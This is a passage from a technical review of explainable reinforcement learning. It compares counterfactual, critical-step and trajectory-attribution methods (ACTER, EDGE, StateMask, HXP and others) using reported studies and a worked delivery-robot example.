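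Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of prepared explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more to understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, and they liked plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best next move in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The study also recorded only people's preferences and did not test how well they understood the agent.

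*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares two ways of explaining a whole policy. A contrastive explanation gives only the differences from a policy the reader already knows, while a complete explanation describes the policy in full. Complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. A contrastive explanation can be shorter, but the reader has to keep the other policy in mind. This may be easier when the user has proposed the alternative, as in van der Waa and colleagues' method.

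### Comparing two routes by their sources of reward

An agent may avoid a route because it passes close to a staircase, even if a fall is unlikely. A list of expected events would not mention the stairs. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by training an extra model for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. (Saulières cites this work under the names of Alabdulkarim and Riedl.) Each model, called an influence predictor, learns from the agent's own experience during training:

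U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from that one source, and the vertical bars remove its sign, so a penalty of −1 counts as 1.

The method resembles reward decomposition, except that an influence predictor estimates a source's influence as if the agent will head for that source, even a harmful one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, the influence of the stairs is 1 for the step onto them, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. These numbers measure how close the danger is rather than how likely the agent is to meet it, so they may exaggerate a danger that the agent reliably avoids.

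When a user suggests a different action, the system averages each predictor along the agent's route and along the alternative route. It then describes the differences in words, for example that the upward route passes through a more dangerous area.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations on 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants did not know which. The researchers assigned the danger after the first prediction so that everyone got it wrong, then showed the correct answer with one of three explanations or none. The next two predictions counted:

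| Explanation | Second prediction right | Third prediction right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

The influence predictors were significantly better than no explanation. Their lead over the other two explanations was not significant, which is unsurprising with about 20 people per group. Participants also rated the influence predictors as more understandable than the Q-values or the heat map.

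Part of the advantage probably came from the wording. The new explanations named the dangerous objects, which was what participants needed to know, while the others gave numbers or colours. Anyone with access to the reward function could have named the objects without training a predictor.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore also checked the predictors against the agent. In the small grid, choosing the action with the most positive and least negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was fairly strong. In a more complex game with 15 predictors, their combined values differed from the agent's value estimates by about 3% on average, over nine runs on one map. The predictors thus seem to reflect what the agent has learned to value, but they failed to account for more than a quarter of its choices in the small grid.

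### Searching for a way to avoid a failure

After a crash, the user may have no alternative in mind. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, search for one. Their method takes the last few actions before a failure and looks for changes that would have prevented it. It judges each candidate by five criteria:

| Criterion | What the search prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | The failure does not happen, given the same weather, traffic and other outside events |
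| Proximity | The new actions are close to the old ones, such as a small reduction in speed instead of a large one |
| Sparsity | Few actions change |
| Stochastic uncertainty | The failure would probably not happen under different outside events either |
| Recency | The changes come shortly before the failure |

Validity is required. The other four criteria can conflict. For example, one late change may only just avoid a crash, while two earlier changes would avoid it in almost any traffic. When actions are discrete, proximity and sparsity both amount to counting the changed actions.

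A change i steps before the failure adds 2i / (k(k + 1)) to the recency penalty, where k is the number of steps the search may alter. With five steps, changing the last action adds 0.07 and changing the first adds 0.33. Gajcin and Dusparic's printed formula omits the i, but their results make sense only if it is included.

ACTER evaluates alternative sequences on each criterion separately instead of combining the criteria into one score. Its genetic algorithm starts with many slightly altered copies of the original sequence, then repeatedly combines and mutates them, favouring candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion. The user receives several of these and can choose between, say, braking and changing lanes.

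Gajcin and Dusparic trained a simulated car that crashed in 247 of 1,000 motorway drives. Their method, ACTER, found alternatives for 89% of the crashes, and these had, on average, an 85% chance of working in different traffic. For comparison, they extended five methods that pick out important moments, including HIGHLIGHTS, to try random replacement actions at those moments. The best of these found alternatives for 53% of the crashes, but each could change only one action, which gave ACTER an advantage.

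In the second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found an alternative for every plant that died. Gajcin and Dusparic write that its alternatives were also the most robust to chance in this task, but in their table every method scored on this criterion has 0.0.

In their user study, sixty people looked at ten explained crashes and then diagnosed nine new ones without help. Half had seen ACTER's full explanations, and the others had seen only which action to change. Both groups found the right action in about 42% of cases. Those who had seen the full explanations corrected it in 17% of cases, and the others in 18.5%. Yet the people who had seen the full explanations were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, and they rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence "a worrying discovery".

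The test was demanding because each explanation covered only one crash, and participants had to apply it to others. They might have done better at explaining the crashes they had already seen. The result still matters, because an engineer who wants to prevent future crashes needs to generalise in the same way.

### The best sequence with at most k changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, define the problem more precisely. Given the record of one run, they change at most k of its actions to find the sequence that would have earned the highest total reward in that run's circumstances.

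The difficult part is "in that run's circumstances". Transition probabilities show how often an action leads to each state, but not where a different action would have led on the same day with the same luck. For this, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a structural causal model, which treats the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise term:

s′ = g(s, a, U)

The noise U stands for everything else that affected the result. A program can infer from the record which values of U are possible, hold them fixed and substitute a different action.

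They take the form of g from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Each possible next state x gets a score, and the highest score wins:

s′ = the x with the largest log P(x | s, a) + U(x)

Each U(x) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. This makes each state's chance of being selected exactly equal to its transition probability. To answer a counterfactual question, the program draws 1,000 sets of random numbers that would have produced the state that actually followed. It then reuses them with a different action and counts how often each state is selected.

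Suppose the ring road has a queue on 20% of days and the road through town has one on 40%. Today the car took the ring road and met a queue. Would the road through town have been better?

| Assumption about chance | Probability that the town road had a queue today |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max model | 100% |
| The two roads are independent | 40% |
| The two roads never have queues on the same day | 0% |

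In the Gumbel-Max model, the random number for "queue" was high enough to produce a queue on the ring road, where one is unlikely, so it must also produce one in town, where a queue is more likely. This is an example of counterfactual stability, which means that the real outcome changes only if the new action makes it less likely relative to some other outcome.

Stability is a sensible assumption if snow caused the queue, because snow slows both roads, but a poor one if a lorry broke down. Recording more journeys would not show which of the three assumptions is right, because each car takes only one road and all three fit the records equally well. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Oberst and Sontag, and adopt the Gumbel-Max model to obtain a definite answer. Traffic cameras on both roads could show which assumption is right here, but there is no record of how a patient would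 have responded to a treatment they did not receive.

Once the counterfactual probabilities are fixed, the search is straightforward. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. At each step there are two options:

- keep the recorded action a, for an expected reward of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action b, for an expected reward of R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

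The sums run over the possible next states s′, P is the counterfactual probability at that step, and h is the larger of the two results. When c is 0, only the first option remains. The program uses dynamic programming, which means it works backwards from the last step and stores each result for reuse. The amount of computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions and T steps.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 session themes. A patient with 20 sessions has more than 1.1 million alternative sequences that change up to three actions, but n²mTk is only 16,500.

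The best three changes would have made little difference for most patients. Only a fifth had an expected improvement above 3%, which Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret as a sign that most therapists had chosen nearly as well as possible. One patient had an expected improvement of 9.5%. The recommended changes replaced some of this patient's sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the tenth session, when the depression was getting worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

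Her comment supports one recommendation, but it does not test the method, and no therapist used the explanations. Tsirtsis and colleagues say the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and they recommend trying other models and running a study with therapists.

The method also produces a policy rather than a single alternative, because the best theme for one session can depend on how the previous one would have gone. Users therefore see several possible sequences. Each patient had fewer than ten when up to four changes were allowed, but in simulations with more randomness the number rose quickly as more changes were allowed.

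### When the state is continuous

Five levels of severity work better for a questionnaire than for a patient in intensive care, whose blood pressure can take any value. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, prove that finding the best alternative sequence is NP-hard when states are continuous. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

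Their proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. It converts any such list into a record of states, actions and rewards for which the best counterfactual reward reaches a certain value only if the list can be split equally. A fast method for finding the best sequence would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly, and that problem is already known to be hard.

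Dynamic programming fails with continuous values because it relies on reusing results, and almost every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With five levels, many sequences lead to the same level, so one calculation can be used for all of them.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez instead use A* search, a standard algorithm for finding the best path through a branching set of options. For each partial sequence, it adds the reward so far to an upper limit on the reward still to come, and it extends the sequence with the highest sum. Since the limit is never too low, the first complete sequence it selects is the best one.

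To calculate the limit, they assume that similar states develop similarly under the same treatment and the same noise. If the total reward from a nearby state onward can be at most 50, for example, the limit for the present state is 50 plus an allowance that grows with the distance between the two states. The search can be as slow as trying every sequence, but it was much faster on real records. For patients with 12 time steps, 25 possible treatments and up to three changes, there were over 3 million sequences, and the search did about as much work as trying 7,355 of them.

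The noise is also simpler to handle because it can be calculated from the observed outcome, so each alternative sequence has exactly one outcome. In their model, the next state is a prediction plus the noise multiplied by a spread. Suppose the model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 with a spread of 2, and the patient's real score is 10, so the noise was 1. If it predicts 6 with a spread of 1 for another treatment, the same noise gives a counterfactual score of 6 + 1 × 1 = 7.

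Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez analysed records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the aim was to lower the organ-failure score over time. With three actions changed, the median improvement was 5%, and 176 patients would have improved by at least 15%. They suggest that doctors examine these unusual cases more closely.

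These percentages are predictions by the same model that guided the search. A search for the highest predicted benefit tends to select sequences whose benefit the model overestimates, so some of the 176 cases may reflect errors in the model. The predictions also depend on the assumption that nothing outside the record influenced both the treatment and the result. If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down, the model could wrongly attribute those patients' worse results to the fluid.

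Chance also remains a problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that data can determine the counterfactuals if each measurement has its own noise term, as in their experiments. That condition is another assumption about how the world works. They cite a proof that in the more general version of their model, two models can fit unlimited data perfectly and still give different counterfactuals.

### Answers in terms of conditions and costs

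If a passenger proposes a route that was impossible, explaining why it wasn't taken may not require a simulation. Saulières reports that Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) describe each action by its preconditions, effects and cost. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that this work answers users' "why not?" questions. If the passenger suggested leaving the ring road and crossing a bridge, such a system could answer that a precondition failed because the bridge was closed. If every step was possible, it could compare costs, in this case travel times, and answer that the detour would have taken eight minutes longer.

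An answer of this kind is short and easy to check. But the symbolic description stands in for how actions work in the agent's environment, and it may be wrong or lack a term for what mattered. Soni (2024) adds a step that identifies the type of user asking, to give a more suitable explanation. For instance, a passenger might want to hear about the eight minutes, and a traffic engineer about the closed bridge. Saulières classes both works as human-readable decision processes because they make the actions readable, although they can serve the same purpose as a counterfactual sequence.

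### Does a better alternative explain the agent?

An alternative sequence of actions that would have turned out better does not prove that the agent made a mistake, because the agent may have been unlucky. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that even an optimal policy can choose actions that look poor in retrospect.

A mistake can have several causes. Suppose ACTER finds that braking one step earlier would have prevented a crash. The car may not have detected the vehicle ahead, may have misjudged its speed, or may have learned to accept the risk to save time. An engineer would repair each of these differently, but ACTER's explanation is the same for all three. ACTER needs the recorded actions and a simulator, but it doesn't examine how the agent chose. Neither do the methods of Tsirtsis and his co-authors, whose two medical studies analysed decisions by therapists and doctors.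 Both approaches would give the same explanation for any agent that had made the same choices in the same circumstances, so they explain the outcome of a run better than the agent itself.

The methods that start from a user's question reflect the agent more closely, because they use its Q-values or models trained alongside it. They also let the agent respond to the new situation. ACTER and the searches for at most k changes instead count every departure from the recorded actions, even after the alternative has reached completely different states. If the car had gone through town, it would have had to steer differently at every junction, and these methods would count each turn as a further change. They are therefore likely to miss an alternative that consists of one decision and the actions that follow from it.

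In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), Love, Andriella and Alenyà explain the decisions of a robot controlled by a behaviour tree, a program that tests conditions and runs actions in a set order. Their method automatically builds a causal model from the tree's structure and knowledge about the robot's surroundings. To answer a question of the form "Why A and not B?", it searches this model for a change that would have led to B.

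In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person has to repeat a series of symbols. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the series. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the series if the level had been 0.7 or below. The system stores earlier states and actions, so an explanation can also refer to events several steps earlier.

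ACTER looks for different actions that would have changed the outcome, whereas Love and colleagues look for different conditions that would have changed the robot's decision. Their explanation gives the robot's actual reason because they can read the rules it follows. A trained neural network has no list of rules to read, but an engineer could look for a counterfactual state at some point in the recorded run, such as one in which the vehicle ahead is easier to see and the car brakes.

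## How are the decisive steps in a sequence found?

An engineer looking for a counterfactual state in a recorded run must first know which part of the run to examine. If a car sets its pedals ten times a second, a twenty-minute journey has 12,000 steps, few of which affect the arrival time. Several research groups have built methods that score each step of a finished run by how much it mattered to the result. The methods define "mattered" differently, so the choice of method can determine whether the engineer finds the mistake.

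### A robot that ignores its battery

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and needs three moves to reach its goal, passing through cell one and cell two. Each move gives a reward of −1 and uses one unit of battery, and a delivery gives a reward of 10. Before leaving the depot, the robot can charge, which gives a reward of −1 and adds two units of battery. On the way, it can stop. Stopping, or trying to move with an empty battery, gives a reward of −5 and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted.

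In training, the robot always starts with four units of charge, which is more than enough, so it learns to ignore its battery. Its learned value is 10 − 3 = 7 for leaving the depot and 6 for charging first. Moving on has a learned value of 8 at cell one and 9 at cell two, and stopping has a value of −5 at both.

In a test, the robot starts with two units. It leaves at once, reaches cell two with an empty battery and fails there, for a return of −1 − 1 − 5 = −7. To look for the decisive step, one can compute the gap between the robot's highest and lowest Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS uses as its measure of state importance. One can also replay the test from each step with the other action, then let the robot follow its policy.

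| Step | Gap in the robot's Q-values | Return from here in the test | Return with the other action | Gap in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 7 − 6 = 1 | −7 | 6 | 13 |
| Cell one | 8 − (−5) = 13 | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| Cell two | 9 − (−5) = 14 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The two rankings are opposite. The robot's Q-values rank cell two highest, where no action could have saved the delivery, and give almost no weight to the depot, where charging would have turned −7 into 6. The Q-values are correct for a robot with four units, but they are wrong in this run for the same reason that the robot failed, so ranking steps by them misses the decisive one.

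Comparing the robot's expectations with what happened does not locate the mistake either, because the robot was wrong by 14 each time. It expected 7 from the depot and got −7, 8 from cell one and got −6, and 9 from cell two and got −5.

### Predicting the final reward

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, do without the agent's values. Their method needs only the states, actions and rewards of many past episodes (complete runs), from which it learns to predict an episode's final reward:

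1. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each state and action into a short list of numbers. A small second network turns the list for the last step into a description of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, computes a number fₜ for each step t. It measures similarity as k = αₜ²kₜ + αₑ²kₑ, where kₜ compares two steps, kₑ compares the episodes they come from, and the two α values set the balance.
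3. A weighted sum of these numbers predicts the final reward: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise. The weight wₜ gives the importance of step t.

In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so the fortieth step gets the same weight in every game. To explain one particular game, Guo and colleagues add that game's steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones. They also describe a variant in which a small network computes separate weights for each episode.

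The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps. A thousand episodes of 200 steps contain 200,000 steps, and the cube of that is 8 million billion. Guo and colleagues therefore summarise the data with a much smaller set of representative points, and they report that training then takes only a little longer than for simpler methods. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a similar Gaussian process to predict rewards as part of a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave.

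To test whether the highlighted steps matter, Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken stretch of them, replay the game up to that point, and make the agent act at random until the stretch ends. The agent then finishes the game in its usual way. A good explanation picks out a short stretch that changes the reward a lot. In the form that later researchers use, the fidelity score is

log(change in reward ÷ largest possible change) − log(length of stretch ÷ length of game)

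With natural logarithms, a stretch scores log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3, if it takes up 5% of the game and changes the reward by half the maximum. In Pong and in two contests between simulated humanoid robots, EDGE scored better than the alternatives, which included heat maps over time and networks with attention modules.

In another test, the researchers found the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 games the agent had won, then made the agent act at random at those steps in new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE picked the steps, compared with 20 to 30 when the other methods did. In the two robot contests, EDGE led the next best method by only one or two points.

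Explanations of single games are harder to assess. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, as the ball passed the paddle. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the agent made its mistake earlier, when it moved to the wrong place, and the highlighted steps show the failure rather than its cause.

The delivery robot has the same problem. When some runs start with two units of battery and others with four, the battery level predicts the reward equally well at every step, so a model that only predicts rewards will not necessarily single out the step at the depot. If all the runs start with two units, they all end with the same reward, and there are no differences in reward to predict.

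### Finding critical states in video

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, leave out the actions as well, so their method works on recordings that show only what happened. One network learns to predict the return from a sequence of frames. Another, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies each frame by its score so that low-scoring frames fade out. The detector learns to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

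- the prediction error on the faded sequence, so that it keeps the frames that predict the return
- the sum of the scores, so that it keeps few frames
- the prediction error on the reverse sequence, where high-scoring frames fade out instead, with a minus sign so that the leftover frames are useless for prediction.

In a small grid world, an agent had to find a key, unlock a room and reach a ball. People labelled the critical states, such as the moment before the agent picked up the key. The detector achieved an F1 score of 80%, which combines the share of critical states it found with the share of its choices that were right. Without the second and third quantities, the score was 69%.

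The detector's scores also depended on what had happened earlier. States next to the opening of an ordinary door scored 67% on average when the agent had no key and 81% when it had one. But ordinary states scored about 54%, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

In Pong, random actions at the 30 highest-scoring frames lowered the agent's win rate by 78 points. Liu and colleagues compare this with 65 points for EDGE, a figure they took from the earlier paper. Their own control is a more informative comparison, because random actions at 30 randomly chosen frames still lowered the win rate by about 55 points. Much of the drop therefore came from the number of random actions rather than their timing.

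The detector also transferred badly. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one agent and used it to attack another, trained from a different random starting point, the win rate fell by 31 points, only half as much as when they attacked random frames. With a detector trained on several agents, the win rate fell by 85 points. Training a detector takes a lot of data. The Pong recordings came to 23,500 games and took up 174 gigabytes for one agent and 352 for several.

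A video shows the robot at the depot and later stranded at cell two, but not whether charging would have changed the result. The detector finds frames that predict the return, and like EDGE, it can pick out a sign of failure instead of its cause.

### Randomising the steps that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the change of action into the method itself. They train a second agent, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the original agent act or to replace its action with a random different one. The mask tries to randomise many steps while keeping the expected return η close to the original:

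minimise |η(with mask) − η(without mask)|

The more likely the mask is to leave a step unchanged, the more important the step is. In Pong, the agent can do almost anything while the ball travels away from it, so the mask randomises those steps, but not the steps when the ball approaches.

The mask learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs a simulator and must be trained separately for each agent. Training took 800 steps for a simple balancing task and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II. Once trained, the mask scores a recorded run quickly. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' returns by 5% on average and 15% at most.

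Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two scores taken from the agent's values. One score uses the value of the state, and the other uses the gap between the highest and the average Q-value. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate falls when the agent acts at random in the 10% of steps that each method ranks highest.

| Game | EDGE | State value | Q-value gap | StateMask |
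|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (humanoid robots) | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask did best in all five games and had the highest fidelity scores in all ten. Its advantage was clear in Pong but small in Connect 4. In StarCraft II, randomizing the actions at the steps picked by any of the methods did great damage, which suggests that making 10% of actions random may be enough to lose the game, whichever steps are chosen. The table has no column for randomly chosen steps, so this cannot be ruled out.

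The design of the comparison also favours StateMask, because both the test and the mask's training randomise actions. This doesn't make the result wrong, but the test cannot show whether a better action was available at a step, which engineers often want to know.

Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a robot taking penalty kicks, with each method's critical steps marked, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Among them, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was strong and 59% when it was weaker. However, a viewer who saw the delivery robot fail at cell two might well find cell two the most intuitive answer.

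StateMask can find the delivery robot's mistake, but only if the engineer trains the mask on two-unit runs. In those runs, changing the action at the depot alters the return by 13, so the mask does not randomise that step. Under the original training conditions, the changes in return are 1, 13 and 14, and the mask gives the same misleading ranking as the robot's Q-values. Cheng and colleagues also note that the mask may miss a good step and a bad step that cancel out in the same run, because it can randomise both without changing the return.

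*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training by assuming that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. If that is true, randomising cannot raise the average return, so the mask only has to maximise the return plus a small bonus for each randomised step. This cut training time by an average of 17%, with similar fidelity.

For the delivery robot with two units, the assumption fails at the decisive step, leaving the depot. Any alternative to that step is an improvement, so the simplified mask would get a higher return by randomising it and would rate it as unimportant. The earlier StateMask experiments are consistent with this, since a version that maximised the masked agent's return gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

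RICE also provides a practical test of the critical steps by using them as extra starting points for further training. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when starting from randomly chosen steps and 13.4 with ordinary further training. The choice of steps therefore improved learning in the driving task, but it made almost no difference in a simulated hopping task. Cheng and colleagues note that a critical step is not always worth practising, since the agent may already take the best action there.

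*MAGIC-MASK* extends the same approach to several agents that share information about masked states.

### Scoring actions against a stated condition

All of these methods explain the reward, but a user may care about something else, such as why a drone ended up so close to a tree. HXP, which Saulières and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the user name any condition d that is true at the end of the run. The method then scores each action by how much it raised the probability of d:

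importance(s, a) = P(d after a) − average of P(d after a′) over the other actions a′

Each P is the probability that d is true k steps after the action, if the agent follows its policy afterwards. If moving right gives a 60% chance of reaching a goal and the three other moves give 50%, 40% and 30%, the score for moving right is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Saulières notes that HXP uses the environment's own functions, whereas EDGE and the video detector have to learn a model first.

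For the delivery robot with k = 3, the condition "there was no delivery" singles out leaving the depot as the decisive step. That action scores 1, because the robot would have delivered if it had charged. The actions at cells one and two score 0, because stopping there would not have led to a delivery either. The condition "the battery is empty" also gives a correct answer, but it doesn't single out the depot. The three actions then score 1, 1 and 0, because stopping at cell one would have saved the last unit.

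The score also depends on the horizon k. With k = 2, a robot that charged first would still be on its way when the calculation ended, so "there was no delivery" would be true whatever it did at the depot, and that step would score 0.

The average in the formula can also mislead. Suppose the other three moves give chances of 90%, 0% and 0% instead. Moving right then scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is higher than before, even though one of the alternatives would have been much better. A high score means that an action did better than the alternatives did on average, which is weak evidence that it was the best choice.

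The main obstacle is the amount of computation. In Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent often slips sideways, each move can have three results, so looking 12 steps ahead can involve 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences for each action. Saulières and colleagues proved that computing the exact score is hard in a formal sense, so nobody expects to find an exact method that stays fast as the number of steps grows.

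### Working backwards from the end

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) avoids long horizons by explaining a run in short pieces. Its method, Backward-HXP, finds the most important of the last few actions, then identifies which features of the state in which the agent took that action made the final condition likely. Those features become the new condition to explain, and the method repeats the process from that state back towards the start of the run.

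In one example, Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and ends the day no longer hungry. Among the last four actions, eating mattered most. Before eating, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, so this becomes the new condition to explain. Of the four actions before eating, shopping contributed most to it. The resulting explanation is that Bob is no longer hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

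To decide which features to keep, the method starts with all of them and tries dropping them one at a time. It drops a feature if at least a proportion δ of the states that share the remaining features are as good as the original state for reaching the condition. Checking every such state would also take too long, so in the experiments Saulières and colleagues checked at most ten for each feature.

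Ten states is a small sample. With δ = 0.7, a set of features that works in only half of all states would still pass about 17% of the time, because at least seven of the ten randomly chosen states would agree by chance. Backward-HXP therefore computes exact importance scores for conditions that are approximate.

The explanations took 2 seconds for Frozen Lake, 10 for Connect 4 and 13 for a group of drones that had to observe as much ground as possible. Each run had only 12 actions, so these times give little indication of how long it would take to explain a run with thousands.

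The agent won the Connect 4 game, and three of the four highlighted moves set up its winning diagonal. The most important move scored 0.73, but after two steps backwards the condition described one exact board, and the remaining scores were at most 0.003. The same happened in Frozen Lake, where the second new condition specified the agent's position, its previous position and the location of a nearby hole. Almost no action could make such a specific condition likely, so the scores gave very little information.

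A related problem, Saulières and colleagues warn, is that each new condition is a possible cause of the one after it, so after several steps backwards the explanation consists of possible causes of possible causes. Both versions also need a deterministic policy and a transition function that is known or at least approximated. A board game has a known transition function, but for a car in traffic somebody would have to build a model first, and any error in the model would affect the scores.

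### Does selecting successful runs explain them?

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole runs instead of steps. They multiply the Q-value gap in each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

I(s, a) = Q-value gap in s × |V(s) / V(goal)|

The score of a run is the average over its steps. Clifford and colleagues collected runs of the lunar lander task from all stages of an agent's training. They then ranked the runs by this score, by the Q-value gap alone and by four other variants. These are the averages for the five top-ranked runs:

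| Score | Reward | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap alone | 117 | 1,000 |
| Gap × error in the value estimates | 117 | 1,000 |
| Gap × value of the state, scaled between a minimum and maximum | 121 | 1,000 |
| Gap × decisiveness of the policy | 121 | 871 |
| Gap × advantage over the average action | 188 | 433 |
| Gap × value relative to the goal | 207 | 319 |

The Q-value gap alone selected runs in which the spacecraft did not land within the 1,000-step limit, while the new score selected successful landings. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing up to a target height, the difference was about one step in 70.

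These results show that the new score is good at finding successful runs, which is different from explaining them. Each run's reward is already recorded, so anyone can find the best landings by sorting the runs by reward. The score also includes V(s), the agent's estimate of its future return, so it is not surprising that it selects high-return runs. The result also depends heavily on the exact formula, since scaling the same values differently selected runs nearly as poor as those chosen by the gap alone.

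The new score would not help with the delivery robot. The robot ignores its battery, so it assigns the same values and chooses the same actions in the same places in a failed two-unit run as in a successful four-unit run. Both runs would therefore get the same score.

In a more useful step after the ranking, Clifford and colleagues take the best run, forbid the agent's action in each state in turn, and let the agent continue from there. Every alternative turned out worse in the run selected by their score, but some turned out better in the run selected by the gap alone. They take this as evidence for their score, because the explanation of a good run should show that departing from it would have been a mistake.

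But when a run had better alternatives, an engineer can learn from it where the agent went wrong. Applying the same replay to the delivery robot's failed run reveals the missed chance to charge. The replay works on any recorded run, whether or not a score has selected it first.

Clifford and colleagues also acknowledge that a fully trained agent's runs are nearly all equally good, so ranking them is less informative. They suggest looking instead for the few critical states within one run. They class their method as a policy-level explanation, and in Saulières's terms it is closest to a policy summary.

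### Which training runs produced the behaviour?

Another line of research explains an agent's decisions by the training sequences that caused them. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, group the sequences in an agent's training data, train new policies leaving out one group at a time, and see how the decisions change. If the car no longer brakes near children when a certain group is left out, that group helps explain why the original car brakes.

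*TREX* adapts the idea to agents with several objectives, such as a running robot that should be fast but also save energy. It collects new runs from the finished agent, cuts them into pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces, such as long leaps or short strides. It then trains one policy on all the pieces and others that each lack one group. For two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂, the influence of a group is

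|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

where each ΔR is the relative fall in the return for that objective when the group is missing. (The printed formula has ΔR₁ in both places, which appears to be a misprint.) Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and that removing the long leaps lowers the speed return by 20% but raises the energy return by 10%. The influence is |0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1| = 0.15. If both returns fell by 20%, it would be 0, because the leaps would not favour one objective over the other.

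This requires a new round of training for every group. The pieces come from the finished agent, so they show which habits a policy needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour, but not which experiences the agent originally learned it from.

Neither method would explain the delivery robot's failure well. The robot failed because it never had runs that started with a low battery. Removing groups of four-unit runs one at a time cannot reveal that two-unit runs were missing.

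### The same failure, explained through an action or the policy

An engineer who asked only about the robot's action at the depot would get an accurate but unhelpful answer. Reward decomposition gives the robot's reason for leaving at once:

| Action | Delivery | Moves | Charging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Charge, then leave | 10 | −3 | −1 | 6 |

The robot left because it expected to deliver either way and charging would have reduced its reward by 1. Nothing in this explanation suggests that the delivery was at risk. Shapley values would also be correct in giving the battery no credit for the choice, since the robot would have left at any battery level. A search for a counterfactual state would be more informative, because it would find no battery level at which the robot would charge. But the engineer would have to know to ask about the depot.

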